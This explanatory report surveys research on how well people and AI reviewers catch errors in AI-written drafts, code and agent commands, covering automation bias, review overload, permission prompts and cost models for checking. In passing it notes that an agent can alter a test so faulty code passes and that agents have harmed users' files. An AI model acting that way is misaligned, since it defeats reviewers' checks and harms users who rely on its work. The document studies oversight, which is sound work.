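Readers correct many more errors when they know where to look. In the two passages where Shafto printed the errors in bold italics, people corrected 83 percent of them, compared with 59 percent in the unmarked passages. A linter or checking model can also show reviewers where to look. The benefit will probably be smaller, because Shafto's marks were always right, while most of a checking model's flags may be false alarms if the draft contains few errors.

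Readers also catch more errors when they can compare each claim with something definite, such as a short passage from the source, a rule they understand, or their own recent knowledge of the case. For the investment brief, a program can look up the figures, so a person shouldn't have to hunt for ones from the wrong year. If a table is scanned too badly for the program to read, the reviewer needs an image of the row with its column headings beside the claim.

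Someone who knows how Amazon reports its costs should check the sentence about its R&D, with the accounting notes open. The checklist for omissions has to be ready before anyone reads the draft. A reader can judge whether the page opens with the answer to the committee's question without seeing the filings.

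## Why reviewers miss more under some conditions, and which remedies work

The same reviewer can catch most errors in one batch and miss many in the next. She is likely to miss a larger share when errors are rare, when she trusts the model's answer over her own, and when she has too much to review. Highlighting doubtful passages has helped people check model-written drafts, but researchers have tested most other remedies only on tasks such as classifying pictures.

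### Rare errors

A reviewer has to decide how suspicious something must look before she flags it. Raising that threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed errors. People tend to raise it when they are looking for something rare.

Up to a point, this is sensible. Let *p* be the share of items that are wrong, and let *L* be how many times more likely a wrong item is than a right one to look this suspicious. If a missed error does harm *M* and a false alarm does harm *F*, flagging the item is better when *L* > ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × (*F* ÷ *M*). When both mistakes are equally harmful, *L* must exceed 1 if half the items are wrong, and 99 if one in a hundred is. But if a missed error is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the reviewer should flag anything with an *L* above 1, even when only one item in a hundred is wrong.

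Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, measured how the rarity of breast cancer affects radiologists who screen for it. Over nine months, they added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to the routine work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3 to 1 percent, and no radiologist reported noticing the additions. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 scans in a single session.

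| | Cancers missed (%) | Normal scans flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work, about 1 percent with cancer | 30 | 20 |
| Single session, 50 percent with cancer | 12 | 27 |

The cancers missed in routine work were visible. At least one of the six radiologists found each of them in the later session, and all six found seven of the 15.

A higher threshold probably explains only part of the difference. The standard model of such decisions assumes that levels of suspicion form two bell curves of equal width, one for normal scans and one for cancers. Under that model, if the radiologists had changed only their threshold, so that they missed 30 percent of cancers instead of 12, they would have flagged about 10 percent of the normal scans, half the actual figure. This comparison is rough because there were only 50 normal scans. Still, people also seem to stop searching sooner when targets are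 rare. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reviews evidence that they inspect less of a display before deciding it contains no target.

The two settings also differed in other ways, since the radiologists knew that the later session was a study. Laboratory experiments that hold the setting constant show the same pattern. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in one simulated baggage check, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50 to 1 percent increased the miss rate fourfold.

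Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary work than in experiments where errors are common. In Beck and colleagues' test with emissions tables, more than half of the scored values were wrong. A reviewer would probably miss a larger share of the errors in a report where one figure in a hundred is wrong.

Attempts to reduce the effect have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a project that tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that helped people find rare targets was to interrupt the search with bursts of frequent targets and tell people whether they had answered correctly, but this also increased false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, instead scattered known targets through the search, again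 with feedback. People missed fewer rare targets, but the improvement was mostly limited to the kind they had practiced on. If the same holds for documents, practice at finding misspelled names will do little to help a reviewer notice figures from the wrong year.

*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reviews three other remedies that reduced misses in the laboratory. The first let people correct their last response, which helps when they habitually answer "nothing here" too quickly. The second had two people read the same scans, although pairs had brought no improvement in the project with seven remedies. The third gave each searcher a different kind of target. A team could copy this by having one person check the figures in a draft and another look for omissions, but these experiments used images, not documents.

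### Models that are usually right

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of a better model's errors because those errors are rarer. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) tested this with a visual search task in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*. Participants looked at 120 images, each showing ten letter-like shapes, and said whether one of the shapes was a perfect T. A box marked the shape that a model had supposedly picked out, but the researchers had placed the boxes themselves so they could set the "model's" accuracy from 50 to 95 percent.

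Overall, people gave more correct answers as the model improved. But they became worse at spotting one of its easiest errors to check, a box around a shape that was not a T, which required looking at only that shape. People almost always caught this error when the model was right half the time, but significantly less often when the model was right 95 percent of the time.

The evidence for this decline is modest. At 95 percent accuracy, each person saw only two errors of this kind. In a follow-up with models that were right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time and made only one kind of error, the trend was similar but not statistically significant.

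Errors of omission caused more trouble at every level of accuracy. People without a model found about 74 percent of the Ts. People using one found fewer than 70 percent of the Ts it had failed to mark, even though the researchers had recruited more reliable participants for that experiment. Many apparently took the absence of a box to mean there was no T.

People who overestimated the model's accuracy did worst. Among participants whose model was right half the time, those who guessed its accuracy correctly gave the right answer on 85 percent of the images it got wrong, compared with 67 percent for those who overestimated it.

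### Trusting the model over one's own judgment

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether medically trained people notice when a model stops working. The 48 participants, whom the paper calls physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 heart recordings and classified them as normal or abnormal with an AI system's help. The instructions gave the system's accuracy as 96 percent, but it was right on 90 percent of the first ten recordings, then 60, 50 and finally 0 percent.

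The participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Each block used the same ten recordings in a different order, so harder cases can't explain the decline. Accepting every suggestion in the first block would have given a participant a score of 90 percent, above the average. By the last block, a participant who ignored the system would have done better than most who used its suggestions.

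Afterwards, only 12.5 percent mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5 percent mentioned it.

Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the system's answer. This didn't help, although researchers often recommend it because it makes people examine the evidence for themselves. These participants' first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, but many of them then changed a right answer to match the system's wrong one. In the last block, they scored 52 percent, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the system's answer first.

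The reason, Schlicker and colleagues suggest, is that as the system got worse, participants lost confidence in their own judgment before they lost trust in the system, perhaps because they had read that it was 96 percent accurate. This explanation is tentative. The last block also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong, and this may itself have confused people.

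When reviewers check a draft against its source, a program could stop them from quietly dropping their own answer in favor of the draft's. For example, a reviewer would look up Amazon's property spending in the filing and type it in before seeing the draft, and the program would record and flag any difference from the draft's figure. None of these studies tested this, and it would be too slow for every figure in a long report.

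An AI label can also make people correct an error less. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an AI system had. The teachers could easily work out the fair grade from a list showing which of the five answers were correct. It was 8 for half of them, making the suggestion too harsh, and 2 for the other half, making it too lenient.

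When the suggestion was too harsh, the teachers' own grades differed from the fair grade by an average of 1.38 points if the suggestion was labelled as human and 1.58 points if it was labelled as AI. The paper's headline figure of 22 percent comes from a regression, while the simple averages differ by about 14 percent. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

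On average, the teachers rated the AI system below the human colleague for ability and fairness. A low opinion of AI in general may therefore be a poor guide to how someone will treat a particular answer. The teachers most likely to leave the harsh AI grade unchanged were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. This fits Beck and colleagues' finding that people with less favorable views of AI caught more errors.

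Warnings help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), students classified pictures of cells as healthy or diseased with help from a biased AI system. The rule was easy to apply because it depended only on whether there were more dark or light cells. Students who read that the system was wrong 20 percent of the time followed its bad advice less than those who read that it was right 80 percent of the time. But in a later experiment, students who had the system and a warning still made more errors than students who worked alone.

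Following bad advice can also change how people work afterwards. Vicente and Matute had the students classify another 25 pictures without the system, and some continued to make its characteristic mistakes. Warnings reduced this effect. A team that tells its reviewers about a drafting tool should probably include the tool's error rate and examples of its typical errors, although the experiment didn't test people reading reports. Megalokonomou, who co-wrote the teacher study, thinks general warnings aren't enough and is helping to develop training that shows teachers when their judgment is likely to fail.

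### More changes than reviewers can examine

Models produce work faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, pull requests per developer had nearly doubled. Total pull requests were 3.1 times as high as in early 2025, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

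| Share of pull requests (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89 | 68 |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39 | about 21 |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50 | about 50 |
| Automated AI review | about 19 | about 84 |

People were doing more reviewing in total, but the number of pull requests had tripled, so the percentage reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, about 39 received a written comment from a person and 11 received no human review. By the end, there were 310 pull requests in the same period, of which roughly 65 received a comment and 99, about nine times as many as before, received no human review.

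The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment doubled. An approval without comment can follow a careful reading, so these figures don't show how many reviews were superficial.

The share of the company's pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, the person who submitted it was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same code base than to open a new feature there. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence that nothing got worse, because a team reverses a change only after somebody notices a serious problem. Security flaws and code that is hard to maintain can go unnoticed for much longer.

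Reviewers may also become more lenient toward agents with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second half, and from 27.9 percent in the first tenth to 42.4 percent in the last. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent. Approvals of human-written pull requests in the same projects did not rise.

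Yu and colleagues think the reviewers were paying less attention. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But reviewers have less to say about code they approve than about code they send back, so better code would produce the same pattern. All the agents received updates during the seven months, and the study did not measure code quality. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports similar results, but it draws on the same collection of pull requests, so it is not independent confirmation.

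Human review of agents' pull requests has, however, become more common in public projects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025, projects merged more than half of these requests without any human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12 percent, close to the steady rate of about 14 percent for human-written ones.

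These findings are compatible because a project can review more of its agents' work while each review becomes less thorough. Many of the reviews are also not independent. On average, the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1 percent of a project's agent-written pull requests. The author was the only person in the discussion for 21.5 percent of human-written ones. Whether the first figure is worrying depends on whether the developer who started the agent counts as the author or as a separate reviewer.

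Projects that review only some changes seem to choose which ones to review. They merged 69 percent of agents' changes to tests without review, compared with 25 percent of the agents' bug fixes. Leaving tests unreviewed is riskier than it looks, because an agent can change a test so that faulty code passes.

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having a second person examine some of the work after a long run of approvals. Both ideas are plausible, but the study did not test them.

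### Requests for permission

An agent can also do harm that doesn't show in the draft, such as deleting files or sending them to an outside address. Many tools therefore ask the user to approve each command before it runs.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent if only 3 percent were harmful. Anthropic therefore commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers, in which a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary one during each session. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

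Anthropic's automatic check, a model that judges each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent). The testers rejected only six that it would have allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The testers worked in a test environment, where they may have been less careful than with their own files. The comparison also doesn't show how often the automatic check blocks safe commands. Even so, the gap is large enough to show that people approving one command after another are a weak safeguard.

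Many users avoid approval requests. In June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let the agent run practically any command without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that the approval step had contributed to the harm in 105 of them. The tool had approved the action automatically in 80 of these, and the request had told the user too little in 31. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

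Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent also said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices did so more often than those who didn't, so awareness of the danger is evidently not enough to prevent it.

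*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or deadlines more than growing trust. It suggests saving the strongest warnings for actions that are hard to undo. Reviewers may also pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes, although they may be rejecting plans because they are unhelpful, not because they are dangerous. For a drafting agent, it is simpler to remove the need for approval by making the source folder read-only, since the agent has to read the files but never has to change them.

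### Remedies for checking drafts

Researchers have tested only the first three remedies in this table on drafts or on statements that imitate a model's output.

| Remedy | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting likely errors and omissions | company profiles written by ChatGPT | people found 48 to 54 percent of omissions instead of 17 |
| Attaching a short quotation to each claim | summaries of news articles | a check took 9 seconds instead of 31 |
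| Letting people flag an error without typing the correction | statements about emissions tables | more errors caught, more false alarms |
| Warning people how often the model is wrong | pictures of cells | people followed bad advice less |
| Judging before seeing the model's answer | heart recordings | no improvement |
| Practice on frequent targets, with feedback | visual search | fewer misses, sometimes more false alarms |
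| Giving each searcher a different kind of target | visual search | fewer misses |

The highlighting experiment is the closest to the work described here. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes how researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture gave Accenture's business researchers text from ChatGPT and asked them to write two executive summaries about companies. One group received plain text. A second group saw statements that might be untrue highlighted in orange and, below the text, a blue list of items from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out. A third group also saw purple highlighting on text that was probably correct.

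People with plain text missed 31 percent more errors than the other groups in the first task and 10 percent more in the second. The difference was larger for omissions. People found 17 percent of them with plain text, 54 percent with orange and blue highlighting, and 48 percent with purple added. Adding purple to mark what was probably right had no apparent benefit, and tasks took 43 to 61 percent longer with all three colors than with plain text. With only orange and blue, the extra time was not statistically significant.

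The highlights were probably better than a real tool's, because people had helped to make them. For comparison, *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked 46,479 machine translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, by how likely each was to be wrong. It estimated that someone who reviewed the riskiest 20 percent would see 40 percent of the major errors, twice as many as in a random 20 percent, but would not see the other 60 percent.

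Highlighting may also make people less careful with the rest of the text. This would match Matzen and colleagues' finding that people with a model were worse at finding the Ts it had failed to mark. People found more of these unmarked Ts when they read that images without a T were the most important to classify correctly. A reviewer could similarly receive a few unmarked claims to check along with the highlighted ones.

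Attached evidence saves time only if it bears on the claim. A list of passed tests won't reveal what *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) calls a silent defect, which breaks a requirement that the tests don't cover. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence that could reveal the particular fault. For the bill-splitting function, useful evidence would be its result when three people split a bill of 100.00.

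In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners. Respondents were more willing to review AI-written pull requests that had a limited scope, a stated reason and evidence beyond the project's automatic tests. They also wanted someone to answer questions and take responsibility for the code after the merge. The survey did not measure whether reviewers catch more errors in pull requests like these. Splitting a large change into smaller ones also creates more requests to approve, which could bring back the problem of repeated approvals.

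An easier remedy is to make flagging an error less work. People in Beck and colleagues' test flagged fewer values when they had to type the right one, so the reviewer of the investment brief could mark a doubtful claim with a single key and leave a second person to look up the figure.

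## Measuring a review and deciding how much checking to do

A team can estimate what its reviewers miss by planting errors in a draft, or by comparing what two people find separately. Both methods tend to make a review look better than it is. If the team also knows roughly how often drafts are wrong, how long an error takes to find and how much harm a missed error does, it can work out how much checking is worthwhile.

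### Planting known errors

Suppose someone plants 20 errors in a long report before a reviewer reads it. She finds 14 of them, or 70 percent, along with 21 real errors. If she catches real errors at the same rate, those 21 are 70 percent of the total, so the report had about 30 real errors and about 9 remain.

Software testers use the same calculation. McConnell (1997), in *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking*, recommends planting errors, from trivial to serious, across the whole program before testing starts. Teams often forget to take them out. With a document, it is safer to keep a clean copy and transfer the reviewer's corrections to it, so that nobody has to look for planted errors the reviewer missed.

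Planting twenty errors gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If the reviewer finds 14 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is 46 to 88 percent, which would leave between 3 and 25 real errors undetected. A team can narrow the range by planting a few errors in each of many drafts and adding up the results.

More planted errors won't help if they are easier to find than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review code that describes computer hardware. Each model reviewed two versions of 42 designs, one with a bug that a code-writing model had made and one with a planted bug. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. Applying the catch rate for planted bugs to the 476 real bugs found would give an estimate of about 9 missed, instead of the actual 28. Mahmud suggests that planted bugs are easier to find because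 each changes one visible symbol, while a model's own bugs sit in code written to look right. The best errors to plant are therefore copies of mistakes that the drafting model made in earlier drafts.

A test with planted errors also has to count false alarms. In Mahmud's main test, GPT-4.1 caught 98 percent of the faulty designs but rejected 59 percent of the correct ones. A reviewer should get credit for a planted error only if she says what is wrong. When Mahmud audited the models' explanations, about 6 percent of their correct "buggy" verdicts did not identify the actual fault.

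### Comparing what two readers find

The second method estimates how many errors remain by having two people read the same draft separately, with no planted errors. Suppose the first reader finds 24 errors and the second finds 20, including 16 that the first also found. The second reader has then found two-thirds of the first reader's 24. If she also found two-thirds of all the errors, the draft has 30. Together they found 28 different errors, so 2 would remain.

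If two readers find *a* and *b* errors, with *c* in common, the estimated total is *ab* ÷ *c*. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, credits the formula to the mathematician George Pólya and proves that its estimate is usually close when the readers are independent and the text has many errors. According to Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example*, two statisticians had already published the formula in 1949, and demographers use it to estimate the number of events such as births and deaths. If the readers find no errors in common, the formula gives no answer because it divides by zero.

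The estimate is too low when the readers share blind spots. Suppose the draft also contains 10 omissions that neither reader could notice. The three counts would be the same, so the formula would still give 30, but the true total would be 40, and 12 errors would remain instead of 2. If both readers are only less likely to notice certain errors, they still have more finds in common than independent readers would, which makes *c* larger and *ab* ÷ *c* smaller.

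Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts for *When Does a Second Model Help?*, so the formula's estimate can be compared with the true total. In one pair of reviews, Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. The formula gives a total of 102 errors, with 17 missed by both models, but they actually missed 65. Independent reviewers would have had only about 24 finds in common. The counts are approximate, because a program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors by location and keywords, and nobody checked the matches by hand.

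Different readers can miss the same errors simply because some errors are harder to see than others. Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, calculated how this affects repeated readings. If every error had a 90 percent chance of being caught each time, one in 10,000 would survive four readings. If the chance averages 90 percent but varies between errors, up to 22 times as many could survive. Tierney's table gives the standard deviation of this variation as 5 percentage points, but the parameters beside it imply about 10.

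Tierney's remedy is to count each kind of error separately. For example, a draft might have 20 misspellings, of which each of two readers catches 90 percent, and 20 figures from the wrong year, of which each catches 20 percent. On average, each reader would find 22 errors, with 17 in common, and the formula would give a total of 28 instead of 40. Applied to each kind separately, it would give the correct total of 20 for each. But the readers would have only about one wrong-year figure in common, so the estimate for that kind would be very unstable.

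Estimates improve with more readers. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compared several capture-recapture models on data from real inspections. With fewer than four inspectors, none was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low. An estimate from two readers is therefore best treated as a minimum.

### Errors among the claims nobody reviews

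When a checking model selects which claims a person will review, the team also needs to know how many errors remain among those left unreviewed. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the error rate among unreviewed items as π(1 − *r*) ÷ (1 − *b*), where π is the share of all items that are wrong, *r* is the share of the errors selected for review, and *b* is the share of all items selected.

The checker in the earlier example flags 67 percent of unsupported claims and 11 percent of supported ones. If 5 of 100 claims are unsupported, it flags about 14 claims, and 1.9 percent of the claims it passes are unsupported. If 20 of the 100 are unsupported, 8.5 percent of the claims it passes are unsupported. A catch rate that is good enough for one drafting model can therefore be too low for another that makes unsupported claims more often.

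### How many minutes of checking are worthwhile

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, sets out a model of how long a reviewer should check a draft. It uses five quantities:

- *q* is the probability that the draft contains an error.
- *V* is the number of minutes the reviewer spends checking.
- κ (kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there.
- *R* is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error the reviewer finds.
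- *c* is the number of minutes an escaped error costs later, including other people's time.

If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − exp(−*V*/κ). The formula comes from the search theory B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s, and assumes that an undiscovered error is equally likely to turn up in each further minute. When κ is 5, the reviewer has a 63 percent chance of finding the error within 5 minutes, 86 percent within 10 and 95 percent within 15.

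The first minute of checking has a probability of about *q*/κ of finding an error. Finding one saves *c* − *R* minutes, because the team repairs the error instead of letting it escape. The first minute therefore saves more time than it takes only if *q*(*c* − *R*)/κ is greater than 1, so *q* must exceed κ/(*c* − *R*). If κ is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, this threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85 percent. When fewer drafts than that contain an error, checking takes more time than it saves.

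After the reviewer has checked for *V* minutes, the probability that the draft contains an undiscovered error falls to *q* × exp(−*V*/κ). She should stop when this probability reaches the threshold, which happens at *V* = κ × ln(*q* ÷ threshold), where ln is the natural logarithm. If 10 percent of drafts contain an error, she should check for 5 × ln(11.8), or about 12 minutes.

### Why a better model saves time before it improves quality

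The table uses the same time figures for better and worse drafting models. The last column gives the total expected time for checking, repairs and escaped errors.

| Drafts with an error (%) | Minutes of checking | Drafts released with an error (%) | Total cost per draft (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15.8 | 0.85 | 22.8 |
| 10 | 12.3 | 0.85 | 18.3 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
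| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

When the model's error rate is above 0.85 percent, the reviewer checks each draft until the remaining risk of an error is 0.85 percent. If a better model lowers the error rate from 10 to 1 percent, she reaches that point 11.5 minutes sooner, but the share of drafts released with an error stays the same. That share falls only when the error rate drops below 0.85 percent, and she then stops checking altogether.

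A team can release fewer errors before then by making errors quicker to find. If attaching short quotations to each claim cut κ from 5 minutes to 2, the threshold would fall to 0.34 percent. With errors in 10 percent of drafts, the reviewer would check for 6.8 minutes instead of 12.3 and release fewer than half as many errors. The threshold also falls if escaped errors do more harm, but then more checking is worthwhile.

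### What over-trust costs

A reviewer who thinks errors are *m* times rarer than they are will check for κ × ln(*m*) fewer minutes and release *m* times as many errors, which adds (*m* − 1) × κ/(*c* − *R*) errors per draft. Each extra error takes *c* − *R* more minutes than repairing it would have, so together they add κ(*m* − 1) minutes. Subtracting the checking time she saved leaves a net loss of κ(*m* − 1 − ln(*m*)) minutes.

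Suppose 10 percent of drafts contain an error, but the reviewer thinks only 1 percent do. She checks each draft for less than a minute instead of 12 minutes, and releases an error in 8.5 percent of drafts instead of 0.85 percent. She saves 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, but the extra errors lose an average of 45 minutes per draft, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A manager who recorded only her working time would see the time saved but not the time lost to errors.

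A reviewer loses much less by trusting drafts too little than by trusting them too much. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are spends an extra 11.5 minutes per draft and prevents errors worth 4.5 minutes, for a net loss of 7 minutes.

### How many clean drafts justify stopping

A team can stop checking only if it has good evidence that the error rate is below the threshold. A short run of correct drafts is not enough, because if 1 percent of drafts contain an error, 50 in a row will still be correct about 60 percent of the time.

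If the error rate is *q*, the chance that *k* drafts are all correct is (1 − *q*)^*k*. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 0.85 percent, the team needs enough drafts that a model with that rate would have at most a 5 percent chance of getting them all right. Solving (1 − 0.0085)^*k* = 0.05 gives about 350 drafts, or 352 with the unrounded threshold. As a rule of thumb, the number of drafts needed is 3 divided by the threshold.

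Someone has to audit all of those drafts and find no errors. If one draft is faulty, the requirement rises to roughly 560 drafts. If the auditors catch only 70 percent of errors, some drafts that look clean won't be, so the team needs about 500 clean audits instead of 352. If an escaped error means more lost time, say 6,000 minutes, the threshold falls to 0.08 percent and the team needs about 3,600 clean audits. All the audited drafts must cover the same kind of task, and the count should restart with each new version of the drafting model.

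### Which results depend on the assumptions

Lijo's model assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters, that repairs introduce no new errors, and that the reviewer raises no false alarms. It also assumes that the reviewer knows the costs, chooses the cheapest amount of checking, and uses all the time she has set aside even if she finds an error early.

If she instead stops at the first error, slightly more errors escape when the model is better. Errors escape in 0.60 percent of drafts when 30 percent of drafts start with an error, and in 0.84 percent when only 2 percent do. If the chance of finding an error doesn't follow Koopman's formula, neither the logarithmic rule for checking time nor the constant rate of escaped errors holds.

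A reviewer who thinks errors are rarer never has a reason to check for longer, so she can't catch more of them. The direction of the over-trust result therefore holds for any pattern of finding errors, but the 33.5-minute loss depends on the search formula. The audit calculation doesn't depend on that formula, provided the team has another way to set the threshold.

Koopman's formula is least realistic for omissions. A reader without a checklist may never notice that an allergy is missing, however long she looks. People also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, so κ may rise as the drafting model improves. In that case, better drafts would save less time than the table suggests.

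### A test on an AI reviewer

Lijo also tested two of the model's predictions, using a task much like the investment brief. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted briefs giving revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, and some of the drafts then received one wrong figure, such as one from an earlier period. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its prompt set the time for each lookup at 3 minutes and the time lost to an escaped error at 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5 percent of drafts contained an error.

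When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, as predicted. The increase was abrupt, though, because in 96 percent of reviews the reviewer looked up either every figure or none. At error rates of 10 percent and above, it checked every figure and no errors escaped, while the model predicts that errors escape at a small, constant rate. Koopman's formula describes a search that never ends, but this search is complete after nine lookups.

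In the over-trust test, 30 percent of 40 drafts contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer was told the true error rate, it caught every wrong figure. When it was told the rate was 3 percent, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and missed a wrong figure in 22.5 percent of the briefs. Using the time values in the prompt, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes later.

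A reviewer warned to treat the stated rate as unverified still missed errors in 17.5 percent of briefs. In 26 of the 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the error. Telling an AI reviewer which figures to check is therefore safer than giving it an untested claim about the drafter's accuracy.

The experiment tested one AI model and no people. The prompt also stated costs that made checking not worthwhile at an error rate of 3 percent, so the model was following its instructions. Human reviewers are seldom given such explicit costs and may respond differently to a wrong error rate.

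Apart from the planted errors, Haiku's 140 briefs contained no mistakes. That is about twice the 67 clean briefs needed at a threshold of 4.5 percent. In a separate comparison on 20 briefs, having Haiku draft and Sonnet review cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write them alone. The finished briefs had no errors with either method.

### Whether the draft saved any time

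A draft saves time only if requesting, checking and repairing it take less time than doing the work by hand. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished one, while GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes. Because of the review time, an expert would work at most 3.6 times as fast as by hand, even if every draft were perfect. An expert who accepted only the 39 percent of drafts rated better than human work, and redid the rest from scratch, would work only 12 percent faster. OpenAI announced that models were roughly 100 times faster, but that figure compares only the model's working time with the expert's and leaves out the time spent on review and repair.

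When a tool saves time but adds errors, Lijo divides the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without GPT-4 took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5 percent of the time, while those who used it took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6 percent of the time. GPT-4 users therefore saved 6.8 minutes per task but made 13.9 more errors per 100 tasks, or 49 minutes saved per extra error. The tool was worth using only if correcting a wrong answer took less than 49 minutes.

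A team can measure this for its own work by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without a draft, timing them, and having someone audit the results without knowing which method produced them. Detecting small differences takes many tasks. METR timed 246 programming tasks this way, and Lijo calculates that the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 25 percent or more.

### When editing costs more than writing

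Short messages are a hard case for drafting tools because they take little time to write. The Dartmouth study *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared models' drafts with the replies that clinicians had written to patients. A checking model measured how much of each draft matched the clinician's reply.

On 100 partly synthetic messages, the best commercial setup was Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing what good replies contain. Its drafts covered 43 percent of the content in the clinician's replies, but only 20 percent of the drafts' content matched hers. She would have to delete the other 80 percent and write the missing 57 percent of her replies herself. Seegmiller and colleagues combine the 43 and 20 percent figures into a score of 0.26, which they interpret as a 26 percent reduction in editing.

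The draft saves the clinician 43 percent of the writing, but she has to read all of it, decide what to keep and delete the rest. If writing time is proportional to length, editing the draft takes longer than writing the reply from scratch whenever those extra steps take more than 43 percent of the time needed to write it. For a reply that takes two minutes to write, the limit is about 52 seconds.

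The comparison probably overstates how much a clinician would edit a draft, because she may be content to send a reply that differs from the one she would have written. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the score was only 0.24, so many of the differences must be matters of preference.

Some edits are essential. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who reported constant nausea. The model's draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36 percent of their replies. Without special prompting or training, the smaller models did so in only 2 percent of their drafts.

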